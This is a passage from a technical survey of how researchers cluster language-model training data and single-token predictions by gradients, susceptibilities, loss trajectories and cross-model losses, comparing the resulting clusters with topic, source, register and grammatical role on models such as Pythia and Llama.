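Chen and colleagues note that training data is still most often divided by source. DoGraph replaces the sources with clusters of gradients, which it recalculates throughout training. It projects the gradients to 5,000 dimensions, sorts them into 11 clusters with k-means, and gives each cluster a weight. The best-performing version gives less weight to clusters whose gradients vary a lot.

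Xu and colleagues compared it with four methods that reweight sources, including RegMix, and one that reweights individual texts by their loss. The scores are average accuracy across nine tasks, in per cent.

| Method | What it reweights | SlimPajama, 300M parameters | The Pile, 1.1B | The Pile, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | nothing | 35.4 | 40.9 | 41.5 |
| DoReMi | sources | 36.5 | 41.7 | 41.6 |
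| DOGE | sources | 36.5 | 40.5 | 41.1 |
| RegMix | sources | 35.7 | 42.1 | 42.2 |
| Data Mixing Law | sources | 35.4 | 40.6 | 41.6 |
| Dynamic loss-based | single texts | 37.2 | 39.9 | 41.7 |
| DoGraph | gradient clusters | 37.9 | 42.5 | 43.1 |

DoGraph had the highest average in all three settings, 0.4 to 1.4 points above the best source-based method. The table gives one score per method and no measure of variation, so the smallest of these gaps is uncertain.

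The results don't isolate the effect of grouping by gradient, because DoGraph also has its own rule for setting the weights. On SlimPajama, its perplexity ranged from 3.09 to 3.31 depending on the rule, with the same kind of clusters each time. DoReMi scored 3.30 with sources, so the choice of rule mattered about as much as the difference between the two methods. The loss-based method reached 3.10 without any groups. (These values are surprisingly low for such small models and may be losses; a loss of 3.09 would correspond to a perplexity of about 22.) The paper doesn't apply DoGraph's rule to sources or semantic clusters, which would have tested the effect of grouping directly.

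The clusters may also be too small and short-lived to count as domains in the usual sense. According to its detailed description, the method clusters each training batch separately. With batches of 48 texts, as in the GPT-2 experiments, a cluster contains about four texts on average, and the clusters in the next batch need not correspond to them.

Shi and colleagues made a more direct comparison by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 examples from Tulu-3, a collection with 18 sources. They kept the same weighting method while changing how they grouped the examples. Grouping by gradients gave an average score of 46.9 on four tasks, compared with 45.1 for grouping by BERT embeddings. In a separate test on nine tasks, grouping by the 18 sources gave 61.4 and using 72 gradient clusters gave 62.3, though part of that gain may come from having four times as many groups. Their method seems to subdivide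 existing categories. If so, it could not group proofs with programs from a different category, which is the example they use to motivate it.

The size of the model that supplied the gradients hardly affected the scores, which were 62.3, 62.4 and 62.5 with models of 500 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Small models therefore produce clusters about as useful as those from larger models, but not necessarily the same clusters.

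Sridharan and colleagues trained a separate set of LoRA weights on each cluster. On their four-dataset mixture, Llama-2-7B scored 59.1% with gradient clusters, 53.3% with embedding clusters and 38.3% with random ones. This is fairly good evidence that gradient clusters are useful for fine-tuning, though the embedding method used five clusters, while the gradient method set the number automatically.

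Gradient clusters can also help when all the data are on one broad subject. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, used them to look for different ways of reasoning in NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems with solutions. They trained models to produce each type of solution on request and split the attempts at each problem among the types. This improved results by up to 10% over standard training. Since all the texts are about mathematics, the gain suggests that the clusters reflect something useful besides broad topic. But in their experiments on number puzzles, dividing the training data at random sometimes helped too, so better results alone don't show that the groups are meaningful.

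## Single-token predictions grouped by gradient and susceptibility

The gradient clusters described so far group whole documents, but a language model makes a separate prediction for every token, and researchers can cluster those predictions too. Many of the resulting clusters follow a token's grammatical or notational role, which is what the token does in a phrase, a formula or a piece of markup. A preposition, for example, has the same role in a court ruling as in a gardening forum post, so the results suggest that clusters can correspond to role as well as to topic, source or register.

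### Gradients of well-predicted tokens

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, clustered single predictions to test the idea that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta. They reasoned that if a model uses the same internal mechanism for two predictions, the gradients of those predictions should be similar. They worked with the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open decoders trained on the Pile. It has 19 million parameters outside its embedding layers. Their method had five steps:

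1. They took tokens from the Pile's test set on which the model's loss was below 0.1 nats, which means it gave the correct token a probability above 90%.
2. They excluded tokens that the model could have copied, namely those completing a three-token sequence that had already occurred in the text. This left a sample of 10,000 tokens.
3. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss for the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers, and scaled it to length 1.
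4. They measured the cosine similarity $c$ of every pair of gradients and converted it to $1 - \arccos(c)/\pi$, which is 0 for opposite gradients and 1 for identical ones.
5. They used spectral clustering to sort the tokens into 400 clusters, an average of 25 tokens each.

Many but not all of the clusters showed some coherent behaviour. In one, the model continues a numerical sequence, so the predicted tokens are different numbers. In another, it predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The text never states the width, so a model has to infer it from where earlier lines ended (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2026). This cluster reflects layout rather than topic or grammatical role. Fixed-width text can be about anything, but some collections contain much more of it than others.

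Most clusters grouped predictions of the same token. Michaud and colleagues inspected them and found that the predictions within a cluster usually also shared a reason. They did not measure this against any labels.

The mathematics of gradients favours clusters that share a predicted token. As with whole documents, the gradient in the output layer depends on the prediction error $r$. If $y$ is the correct token and $q$ describes how the model divides its remaining probability among the wrong tokens, then $r$ points in the direction $q - e_y$, where $e_y$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. For two predictions of the same token, the dot product of these directions is

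$$(q - e_y)\cdot(q' - e_y) = 1 + q \cdot q'$$

The error at the output is the vector of predicted probabilities, minus 1 at the correct token. Suppose two predictions have the same correct token, and scale each error so that its entry for that token is −1. The dot product of the two vectors is then at least 1 and neither is longer than $\sqrt{2}$, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.5. If the correct tokens differ, the −1 entries are in different positions and the similarity is at most 0.5. Michaud and colleagues left out the output layer's gradient, partly because it may contain more information about the output than about the model's internal computation. But the error passes back through the output layer to all the earlier ones, so the correct token probably still influences their gradients.

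Selecting easy tokens also probably favoured notation and grammar over topic in the clusters. A token that a model predicts with 90% confidence is more likely to be a closing bracket or the end of a stock phrase than an informative word about the subject. Michaud and colleagues found that near-zero losses are the most common but contribute little to a model's average loss, most of which comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits.

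A second experiment shows more clearly what clusters correspond to when source and register hardly vary. Michaud and colleagues applied the method to a 33-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They show four of its 400 clusters. One contains the word "time" after "Once upon a", another the comma after an opening phrase such as "One day", and a third the quotation mark that begins a character's speech. In the fourth, the model completes a noun that the story has already mentioned. None of these clusters can reflect a difference in source, and the first three depend more on stock phrases or punctuation than on what a story is about. However, these four clusters are a small sample and were chosen for display.

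Michaud and colleagues say their method is neither very principled nor scalable. It also assumes that each prediction depends on a single skill, which they think is unlikely.

### Susceptibility

A newer method measures how each part of a model responds to a token. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to study the effect of shifting the data from the Pile as a whole towards one source, such as GitHub or legal text. The response to such a shift is an average of responses to single tokens, so researchers can also study the tokens separately. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale with Pythia-14M, an even smaller model with 14 million parameters.

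For a token $y$ in context $x$, the susceptibility of a model component $C$, such as an attention head, is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\big]$$

The covariance is over many slightly altered versions $w$ of the model's weights, sampled near the trained weights, favouring low loss. $L(w)$ is the average loss over the data and $\ell_{xy}(w)$ is the loss on this one token. The term $\phi_C(w)$ is the rise in average loss when only the weights of component $C$ change. The formula also gives the component's first-order response to making this token, in this context, slightly more frequent in the data.

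Suppose four altered versions of one component give the following invented values, where "extra loss" is a token's loss minus the average loss.

| Version | Rise in average loss | Extra loss on token A | Extra loss on token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The component's susceptibility is −0.0125 for token A and +0.0125 for token B. Damage to this component harms the prediction of A more than average and the prediction of B less than average. Repeating the calculation for all 32 components that Gordon and colleagues used in Pythia-14M gives each token a vector of 32 numbers. Two tokens have similar vectors if changes to each component affect both predictions in similar ways.

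### Why similar predictions should lie close together

Gordon and colleagues argue that tokens have similar susceptibilities when they follow their contexts for similar reasons. To define "reasons", they treat the true probabilities of each token after each context as a large matrix and split it by singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern, or mode, pairs a group of contexts with a group of continuations. The propensity $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how strongly context $x$ fits context pattern $\alpha$ while token $y$ fits continuation pattern $\beta$. The susceptibility vector is then

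$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar{\chi}$$

where $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to a pair of patterns and $\bar{\chi}$ is a constant. Propensities depend only on the data, and responses depend on the model. If two tokens have nearly the same propensities, their susceptibility vectors must be close. The reverse doesn't hold, because the model may not respond to the pattern that distinguishes them.

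Gordon and colleagues illustrate this with the token after a full stop, which may be a capitalised word or a line break. One context always leads to a capitalised word, another always leads to a line break, and a third leads to each half the time. If the three contexts are equally common, the decomposition has two modes. The first is the average of the two continuations, and the second is the contrast between them.

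| Context and next token | $s_{11}$ | $s_{12}$ | $s_{21}$ | $s_{22}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a capital, capital | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Always a line break, line break | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.87 | 0.87 |
| Either, capital | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Either, line break | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |

The ambiguous context has no weight on the contrast, so its last two values are zero. Gordon and colleagues' own example shows that their explanation of clusters is too simple. They propose that a cluster forms when its tokens share a large propensity on one matched pair, such as $s_{22}$, to which the model responds strongly. But the two predictable cases have the same values on both matched pairs and differ only on the mixed ones. A model that responded only to matched pairs would therefore put capitals and line breaks together, whereas Pythia-14M has separate clusters for them.

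The theory explains why clusters form but doesn't predict what they will correspond to. A mode could reflect grammar, a website's template or medical vocabulary. Researchers also can't compute the modes of real text, because that would require the true probability of every continuation. The link between particular clusters and particular modes therefore remains a hypothesis.

### Finding clusters by conductance

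Gordon and colleagues took 780,000 tokens with their contexts, 60,000 from each of 13 subsets of the Pile. The subsets include GitHub, arXiv, Wikipedia, court opinions, patents, emails from Enron, and DM Mathematics, a set of computer-generated exercises. They linked each token's vector to its 45 nearest neighbours, with heavier links between closer vectors, and looked for groups with few links to the rest of the network.

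The measure they used is conductance. For a group of tokens $S$, it is

$$\mathrm{Cond}(S) = \frac{w(S, \bar{S})}{\min\big(\mathrm{vol}(S), \mathrm{vol}(\bar{S})\big)}$$

where $w(S,\bar S)$ is the total weight of the links leaving the group, and $\mathrm{vol}$ adds up the weights of all links attached to each token on one side. If the links of a small group add up to 100 and 20 of that leads outside, its conductance is 0.2. A random selection of tokens has a conductance close to 1.

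The algorithm starts from a random token and ranks the tokens around it by how often a random walk that keeps returning to the start would visit them. It then cuts the ranking where the conductance is lowest and groups the tokens above the cut. If the group includes more than 99% of the ranked tokens, the start lies in a dense region without clear boundaries, and the algorithm discards them all. It also rejects groups of fewer than 20 tokens. Then it starts again from a token it hasn't yet visited, until almost none remain.

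This method can leave tokens out, unlike k-means and spectral clustering, which put every item in a cluster. In Pythia-14M it found 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens, which together contain about 64% of the data. Most of the remaining tokens are in the dense middle of the data, so any account of what the clusters correspond to covers only tokens with fairly distinctive susceptibilities.

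### The asterisk and other symbols with several roles

The asterisk shows how the clusters divide a single token by its use.

| Use of the asterisk | Cluster | Data named in the cluster's description |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, as in `3*4` | 15 | Maths exercises, code and arXiv |
| Multiplication in algebra | 57 | Maths exercises |
| Marking italics in Markdown, a simple formatting language | 504 | Scientific and academic writing |
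| Decorating comments in code | 304 | GitHub |

Gordon and colleagues conclude that the model handles multiplication and emphasis by different mechanisms. But the two uses of the asterisk also differ in source. Most asterisks in the maths exercises mean multiplication, while those in biology papers almost never do, so clustering by source would also separate the two uses. Cluster 15 is better evidence than cluster 57 because it contains multiplication signs from three sources.

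A small cluster of 71 tokens gives their conclusion some support because it groups different symbols that have the same role. Its printed examples include underscores that mark emphasis in forum posts, and asterisks around the species name *Mangifera indica* and the term *free energy*. But the cluster also contains underscores with other roles, in mathematical subscripts and program code.

In LaTeX, the typesetting language of most arXiv papers, one dollar sign begins a formula and another ends it. Opening and closing dollar signs fall in separate clusters, and the descriptions of both clusters include arXiv and Stack Exchange. Every formula needs both signs, so they occur in the same documents, and differences in topic, source or register cannot explain the separation. Opening and closing quotation marks also fall in different clusters, but this is slightly weaker evidence because some of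 them are different tokens, such as a quotation mark joined to a comma.

Role may not fully explain how quotation marks are grouped. Most closing marks in ordinary prose lie in one region, while a cluster of quotation marks from code and HTML lies elsewhere. This may be because ending a string in a program is a different role from ending a quotation, or because the model is responding to the kind of text.

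The separation by role also depends on sampling weights that keep the loss low. When Gordon and colleagues replaced this sampling with random noise around the trained weights, the algorithm found only 288 clusters, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate clusters.

### Clusters that cross sources and clusters that don't

The descriptions of the 510 clusters range from grammar found almost everywhere to the habits of a single collection.

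| Cluster | Tokens | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositions such as "to", "on" and "by" | 7,071 | Many kinds of text |
| "be" in "to be" | 330 | Many kinds of text |
| Months and seasons | 312 | Many kinds of text |
| "will" | 226 | Mostly research grant proposals |
| Variable names, often after "Let" | 1,737 | Maths exercises |
| Opening bracket before a multiple-choice option | 201 | Maths exercises |
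| Closing angle bracket of an HTML tag | 183 | GitHub |

The printed examples of "to be" come from patents, court rulings, biology papers, sports news and a comment in a program. They share no topic or source, and their registers differ widely. Different tokens that play the same role can also cluster together. The prepositions do, as do "will", "must" and "should" after a subject, and single-letter variables after a multiplication sign.

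At the other extreme, one cluster consists of the comma after "ECT" in lists of Enron email addresses. This comma has a precise role, but the role occurs in only one source, so it is impossible to tell whether the cluster follows role or source. Topic and source were indistinguishable in the same way when one website published only medicine and the other only law. Many clusters from the maths exercises, such as "True" and "False" as answers, have the same problem.

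Measuring how closely the clusters follow source requires the share of each Pile subset in each cluster, which Gordon and colleagues do not report, even in their appendices. They do give the percentage of each subset's tokens that fit ten broad patterns, such as numbers or function words, but the published results aren't enough to calculate purity or NMI with source. The only evidence for each cluster's source is its description, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote and the researchers checked.

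Even so, the descriptions show that source matters. More than 100 of the 510 descriptions mention the maths exercises, although these supplied only one-thirteenth of the tokens. The exercises repeat the same few templates, so their tokens probably form tight groups that the algorithm finds easily. The sample also took the same number of tokens from each subset, which gave the exercises as much weight as the general web. A sample in the Pile's natural proportions might have produced a different balance of roles and sources.

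Within the maths exercises, the clusters still divide tokens by role, with separate clusters for the "Let" or "Suppose" that begins a problem, the variable it introduces, the word "Calculate" and the answer. The tokens of an HTML link are similarly divided into clusters for the opening bracket, tag name, attributes, closing bracket and end tag. Gordon and colleagues call these linked clusters because an earlier token helps the model predict a later one. In such data, tokens are clustered by role, and the available roles depend on the source.

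Some clusters resemble the features that linguists use to identify register, such as "you" and "your" in informal web text, contractions like "don't", "by" after a passive verb, and "we" after a comma in academic writing. But each of these clusters contains a single feature, while Biber defined his dimensions by features that occur together. A conversational forum post would have tokens in the clusters for pronouns, contractions and questions, and many more in clusters it shares with formal prose, so no single cluster would correspond to its register. Counting how many of a text's tokens fall in each cluster might well identify its register, but Gordon and colleagues did not test this.

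Few clusters look like topics. Two that do are the word "court" in legal documents and the word "control" in scientific text. Topics are rare partly because the method clusters single tokens, and a document about dialysis consists largely of the same articles, prepositions and punctuation as any other. Averaging over the whole document would make its subject clearer, so the role clusters don't contradict the topic clusters that researchers found for whole web pages. Another reason is that Gordon and colleagues sorted the clusters into grammar, maths, code, formatting, fixed phrases and "other", with no separate category for topic.

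### How consistent the clusters are

Gordon and colleagues checked 30 random examples from each of 12 clusters. In seven clusters, more than 90% of the examples they could judge fitted the cluster's theme. The lowest share was 56%, for a cluster of capital letters in names and abbreviations. The 12 are not a random sample of the 510 clusters, because they chose this one for its unusually varied tokens and several others as good illustrations.

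The themes were also somewhat flexible. The main list describes one cluster as the content of closing HTML tags, but its examples include the letter "b" from citation codes in biomedical papers. The researchers widened the theme to "tags or citations" and counted those examples as correct. The examples may share a real role as single letters after a markup symbol, but readers could not have learned this from the first description.

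As in the gradient experiment, most clusters contain few distinct tokens. The average entropy of the tokens within a cluster was 1.23, which is the entropy of about two equally common tokens if the unit is bits, or three if it is nats. The clusters often separate occurrences of the same token by role, and less often group many different tokens that share a role.

### Agreement with sparse autoencoder features

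For an independent comparison, Gordon and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is trained to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. No SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so the researchers used existing ones for three layers of Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features.

A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active in at least 80% of the examples checked, up to 30 per cluster. A feature counted as unusually active on a token if its activation was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth of its values in the surrounding 60 tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. Almost all the matching features were unusually active on fewer than 5% of tokens from other, randomly chosen clusters.

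The match rate is moderate evidence that the clusters reflect something in the model's hidden states as well as in its susceptibilities. But a match does not show that a feature makes the same distinctions as the clusters. Four clusters of the word "and" all match one feature, and four clusters of indentation in code and other text also share one. A feature that responded to every asterisk could match both the multiplication and the italics cluster, and would rarely be active on a random sample of other clusters. A stricter test would compare a feature's activity on the same token in two roles.

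Gordon and colleagues give another reason to interpret the figure cautiously. Several SAE features can be active on one token, but each token belongs to at most one cluster. A token with two overlapping patterns may therefore match a feature for one and a cluster for the other.

### Larger models

Gordon and colleagues repeated the analysis with five larger Pythia models.

| Model | Clusters found |
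|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 510 |
| Pythia-31M | 358 |
| Pythia-70M | 254 |
| Pythia-160M | 311 |
| Pythia-410M | 241 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 249 |

Almost all the clusters in the larger models had a recognisable theme, and most of the themes had already appeared in the smallest model. The researchers offer several explanations for finding fewer clusters in the larger models: their weights are harder to sample well, distances become noisier when vectors have more entries, and a model that responds to more patterns may have less distinct clusters.

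They also took the 510 groups of tokens from Pythia-14M and measured their conductance in each larger model. The values were well below 1, the value for random groups, so the tokens tended to remain close together. Random groups are a weak baseline, though, because most of the 510 groups contain only a few distinct tokens. A group of commas might stay together in any model because all its tokens are commas. Comparing each group with random occurrences of the same token would show whether the division by role persists.

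Sampling may be a serious obstacle in larger models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examined a related measure that relies on the same kind of sampling. It found that standard settings in Pythia-1B moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. Settings strict enough to preserve the predictions produced estimates that depended almost entirely on the settings. If the same problem affected the susceptibilities of Pythia-1.4B, its smaller number of clusters would be weak evidence of how the model organises text.

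Gordon and colleagues studied only Pythia models trained on the Pile. They note that other settings of the clustering algorithm could move the boundaries between clusters. Nobody has shown that the method works on the largest current models. Those models may respond to more abstract patterns than a model with 14 million parameters can learn, in which case topic could matter more, even in single predictions.

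## Training examples grouped by their loss over time

Gradients and susceptibilities describe a model at one point in its training. Researchers can also group examples by how the model's loss on them changed during training. An example's loss trajectory is the sequence of losses on that example at successive checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model.

If a model learns a skill at a particular training step, its loss should fall around then on every example that requires the skill. Examples whose losses fall together may therefore require the same skill. The table shows invented losses for three examples.

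| Step | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6.67 |
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.33 |
| 200 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.00 |
| 300 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.67 |

A and B both improve between steps 100 and 200, while C improves before and after. The average falls by 1.33 in every interval, so plotting it would give a straight line that doesn't show the sudden drops. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) produced this effect in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* with 64 small tasks, each of which was to determine whether two particular bits in a string differ. The loss on each task fell sharply at its own time, but the weighted average declined over a period 22.6 times as long as the typical drop.

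Loss curves are also reproducible across training runs. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models of GPT-2's smallest size on web text, each with different starting weights and data order. They tracked each model's loss on a million tokens in context. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93% of the other tokens' curves. Most of a curve's shape therefore comes from the text rather than from the starting weights or data order.

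It is harder to show that examples whose loss drops at the same time depend on the same skill. A model may learn two unrelated skills at about the same step, and one prediction may need several skills. In another experiment by Minniti and colleagues, each task combined a part of its own with a part it shared with other tasks. The loss on one task fell to a plateau when the model learned the task's own part, and fell again when it learned the shared part. Two such tasks can share a skill and still have quite different loss curves.

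### Question formats in fine-tuning data

Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, used loss trajectories to choose fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Pythia-70M on MathInstruct, a collection of 262,040 mathematics problems with worked answers from 13 datasets, and recorded the loss on each answer every 500 steps. They grouped the trajectories into 100 clusters with k-means and drew similar numbers of examples from each. The larger Pythia-410M did better when trained on 30,000 examples chosen this way than when trained on the full dataset for the same number of steps.

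Examples in the same cluster tended to have the same question format. The paper shows examples from three clusters: word problems with free-form answers, multiple-choice questions with reasoning, and reading passages with questions that require a short program. Subjects vary within these clusters. For example, one passage describes an American football game and another gives recommended iron intakes. The clusters seem to follow register more than subject, but they are a small sample chosen for display.

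Yang and colleagues measured topic, meaning a field of mathematics such as algebra. A single topic dominated most clusters, more so than in clusters of embeddings from a fully fine-tuned Phi-2, a larger model from Microsoft. But they assumed that problems on the same topic share a question format, so this check can't separate topic from format.

They clustered each source separately because the sources' loss trajectories had distinct patterns. This suggests that source, or something correlated with it, affects the trajectories, but they did not measure how well the clusters matched source. Separate clustering may have raised the topic scores, since every cluster from an algebra source would consist mostly of algebra.

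The paper's proof that examples with similar loss trajectories have similar gradients has a gap. Over a small step, the change in an example's loss depends only on the part of its gradient that lies along the path the weights take. The proof bounds the difference between two gradients along that path, then treats this as a bound on the whole difference. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) repeats the paper's conclusion that such examples influence a model in almost the same direction and are therefore redundant.

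Suppose a training step increases each of two weights by 1. If one example's gradient is (−1, 0) and another's is (0, −1), both losses fall by 1, even though the gradients are at right angles. The two examples have the same loss curve but depend on different weights.

### Splitting the loss by direction

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA that can tell such examples apart. It divides each change in loss among several directions in weight space, where a direction is a fixed combination of changes to the weights. The method has five steps:

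1. At regular checkpoints, the researchers find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, keeping each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones.
2. For each example $x$, direction $b$ and interval between checkpoints, they multiply the slope of the loss along $b$ by the distance the weights moved along $b$. They then add a small correction for curvature. With $\theta_t$ for the weights at checkpoint $t$, the main term is

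$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \, \langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

3. They add up these changes over time, which gives each example a separate curve for every direction.
4. They discard directions along which the average loss rises overall. For each remaining direction, they also discard the examples whose loss rises along it.
5. They cluster the curves for each direction separately with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups and leaves outliers unassigned.

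In the two-weight example, one loss falls only along the first weight and the other only along the second, so POLCA would separate them if it used those directions. POLCA can also reveal changes that cancel out in the ordinary loss curve, as when movement along one direction lowers a token's loss by 1 and movement along another raises it by 1. It clusters tokens separately for each direction, so one token can belong to several clusters, which suits predictions that need several skills.

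Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested the method on a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clusters of ordinary loss curves largely matched a digit's position in the answer, but not whether the digit required a carry. In the cluster with the highest share of carries, 51.4% of the digits needed one, which is little more than the 47% or so expected in the tens and hundreds places if the numbers are random. In the best POLCA cluster, 97.3% of the digits needed a carry.

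That comparison favours POLCA somewhat, because the researchers picked its best cluster from up to 50 directions. Random directions reached 90.2%, so most of the gain came from splitting the loss at all. The choice of directions mattered more for finding drops late in training, after the ordinary loss had levelled off. Such drops appeared in 35.5% of POLCA's clusters and 3.1% of those from random directions.

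The researchers also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tracked its loss on 12,600 tokens. Clustering the ordinary loss curves revealed only one simple skill, continuing a noun made of several tokens. Clustering with POLCA revealed a wider range of grammatical patterns. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, appositives (noun phrases that rename the noun before them) formed one cluster, and similar phrases such as list items formed another. When the loss fell for one of these two clusters, it rose for the other.

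These clusters resemble the grammatical roles found by clustering single-token gradients and susceptibilities. But the labelling was designed to find grammar. The researchers labelled clusters using the parts of speech of each token and the three before it, and counted a label as simple if one or two parts of speech covered 70% of the cluster. Of the 26 directions left after filtering, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. The researchers then refined the labels by hand, using the examples nearest each cluster's centre.

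Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that this labelling misses many skills that people could recognise. They used no labels for topic, source or register. All the text came from Wikipedia, so the source was constant and the register nearly so, but topic varied, and a cluster of terms from chemistry articles could have gone unnoticed.

### Losses compared across many models

A text's losses under many finished models also form a vector. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, measured the losses of 90 open models on pages from 9,841 websites. Because the models divide text into tokens differently, they converted each loss to bits per byte:

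$$\text{BPB} = \frac{L_T\,\ell}{L_B \ln 2}$$

Here $\ell$ is the average loss per token, $L_T$ the number of tokens and $L_B$ the number of bytes. This also stops longer texts from having higher losses simply because they are longer.

The first principal component of these vectors separated the websites by language, and the second followed their average loss, or difficulty. Among the English websites, Thrush and colleagues noticed smaller clusters for luxury goods, legal services, academic research and funeral homes. Each cluster contains many websites, so a single source can't explain it. The clusters could reflect topic or register, since funeral homes' websites, for example, share both a subject and a purpose. Thrush and colleagues didn't measure how well the clusters match any label.

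The researchers used the losses to select training data, favouring websites where models with lower loss scored higher on a benchmark. For LAMBADA, which asks models to complete passages from novels, the ten most strongly correlated websites included three personal blogs and three sites about or containing books. For a school science test, they included two children's hospitals and several opticians. The losses may therefore carry information about both the kind of text and its subject. However, a model's average loss over all the websites predicted its benchmark scores almost as well as the researchers' weighted method, so a large part of the variation reflects how good each model is in general.

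*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) removes differences in general quality and difficulty. The researchers computed the log-likelihood $\ell_{is}$, which is the negative of the total loss, for 1,018 models on 10,000 short texts from the Pile. They then subtracted the average for each model and each text, and added back the overall average:

$$q_{is} = \ell_{is} - \bar{\ell}_{i\cdot} - \bar{\ell}_{\cdot s} + \bar{\ell}$$

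A positive value means that model $i$ predicts text $s$ better than expected from the model's overall quality and the text's difficulty. The texts still formed clusters, so average difficulty can't be the only cause. Length is also an unlikely cause, because the researchers cut the texts into pieces of at most 1,024 bytes, and the average piece had 972.

Models specialised in programming did comparatively well on GitHub and Stack Exchange, which suggests that code or technical subject matter affected the losses in both sources. Such patterns also depend on which models the researchers include, since models trained on code make differences between code and prose more visible.

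### Frequency, difficulty and length

Token frequency may be the most serious alternative explanation for similar loss curves. Chang and colleagues defined a token's age of acquisition as the training step, on a logarithmic scale, at which its smoothed curve is halfway between the loss from random guessing and its lowest loss. Frequency in the training data explained 76.3% of the variation in this age. Adding five other properties, including part of speech, context length and how likely the token was after the previous four, raised the figure only to 78.1%. A model may therefore learn "dialysis" and "plaintiff" at the same time simply because they are equally rare.

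This result is a correlation, but Minniti and colleagues changed frequency directly. Their model learned the simpler tasks first when composite tasks were 1.1 times as common as the simpler tasks they built on, but it learned most of the composite tasks first when those were five times as common.

Word frequency affects loss especially early in training. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that many loss curves first move towards the loss that predicting from word frequency alone would give. According to *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024), Pythia models mainly learn to predict frequent tokens in the first 256 steps and improve on rarer ones later.

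Effects of word frequency can also look like effects of meaning. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) compared Pythia-70M's loss on metaphors with the metaphors' novelty scores. The correlation peaked at 0.62 after 128 training steps and had fallen to 0.45 by step 8,000. Word frequency alone had a correlation of 0.63 with novelty.

Frequency explains much less about other parts of a loss curve. In the study by Chang and colleagues, it accounted for 26.8% of the variation in final loss and 8.3% of the variation in how much the loss rose again during training, so skills, topic or register could explain more of those features. Frequency also does not easily explain why POLCA separated appositives from list items, because both clusters consist of noun phrases and their curves moved in opposite directions.

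*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that skills emerge in a stable order across models. The researchers predicted the training curves of new composite tasks from the models' internal representations, explaining 68% to 84% of the variation on average. This supports a link between curves and skills, but models trained on similar data would also share an order if it depended on how often each skill appears in the data.

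An example's difficulty affects how high its loss curve lies. Suppose a fourth example, D, has losses of 10, 10, 8 and 8 at the four steps in the table at the start of this section. D improves exactly when A does and by the same amount, but the Euclidean distance between their curves is 8, compared with 4.5 between A's and C's, so k-means would tend to group A with C. Subtracting each example's average loss would make the curves of A and D identical.

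The one English skill found with ordinary loss curves may itself reflect difficulty. Chang and colleagues found that the later tokens of a word reach a low final loss, as expected once the first token has narrowed the choices. But removing differences in the level of loss isn't always enough. In the addition experiment, clustering the changes in loss instead of the losses raised the best share of carries only from 51.4% to 52.4%.

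The length of an answer can affect an example's loss curve. S2L's formula sums the loss over an answer's tokens, so a 200-token answer would have ten times the loss of a 20-token answer that was equally hard per token. Averaging over tokens removes that difference, but stock phrases still matter more in short answers. A four-token phrase such as "The answer is:" makes up a fifth of a 20-token answer and a fiftieth of a 200-token one. In S2L's examples, the answers to reading questions are two-line programs, while the multiple-choice answers contain longer reasoning. Clusters that seem to follow question format could therefore partly reflect answer length.

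## Sparse features that are active in the same documents

Instead of clustering texts or predictions, researchers can cluster the features inside a model and then check which texts activate each group. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, did this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose features add up to an approximation of each hidden state $x$:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

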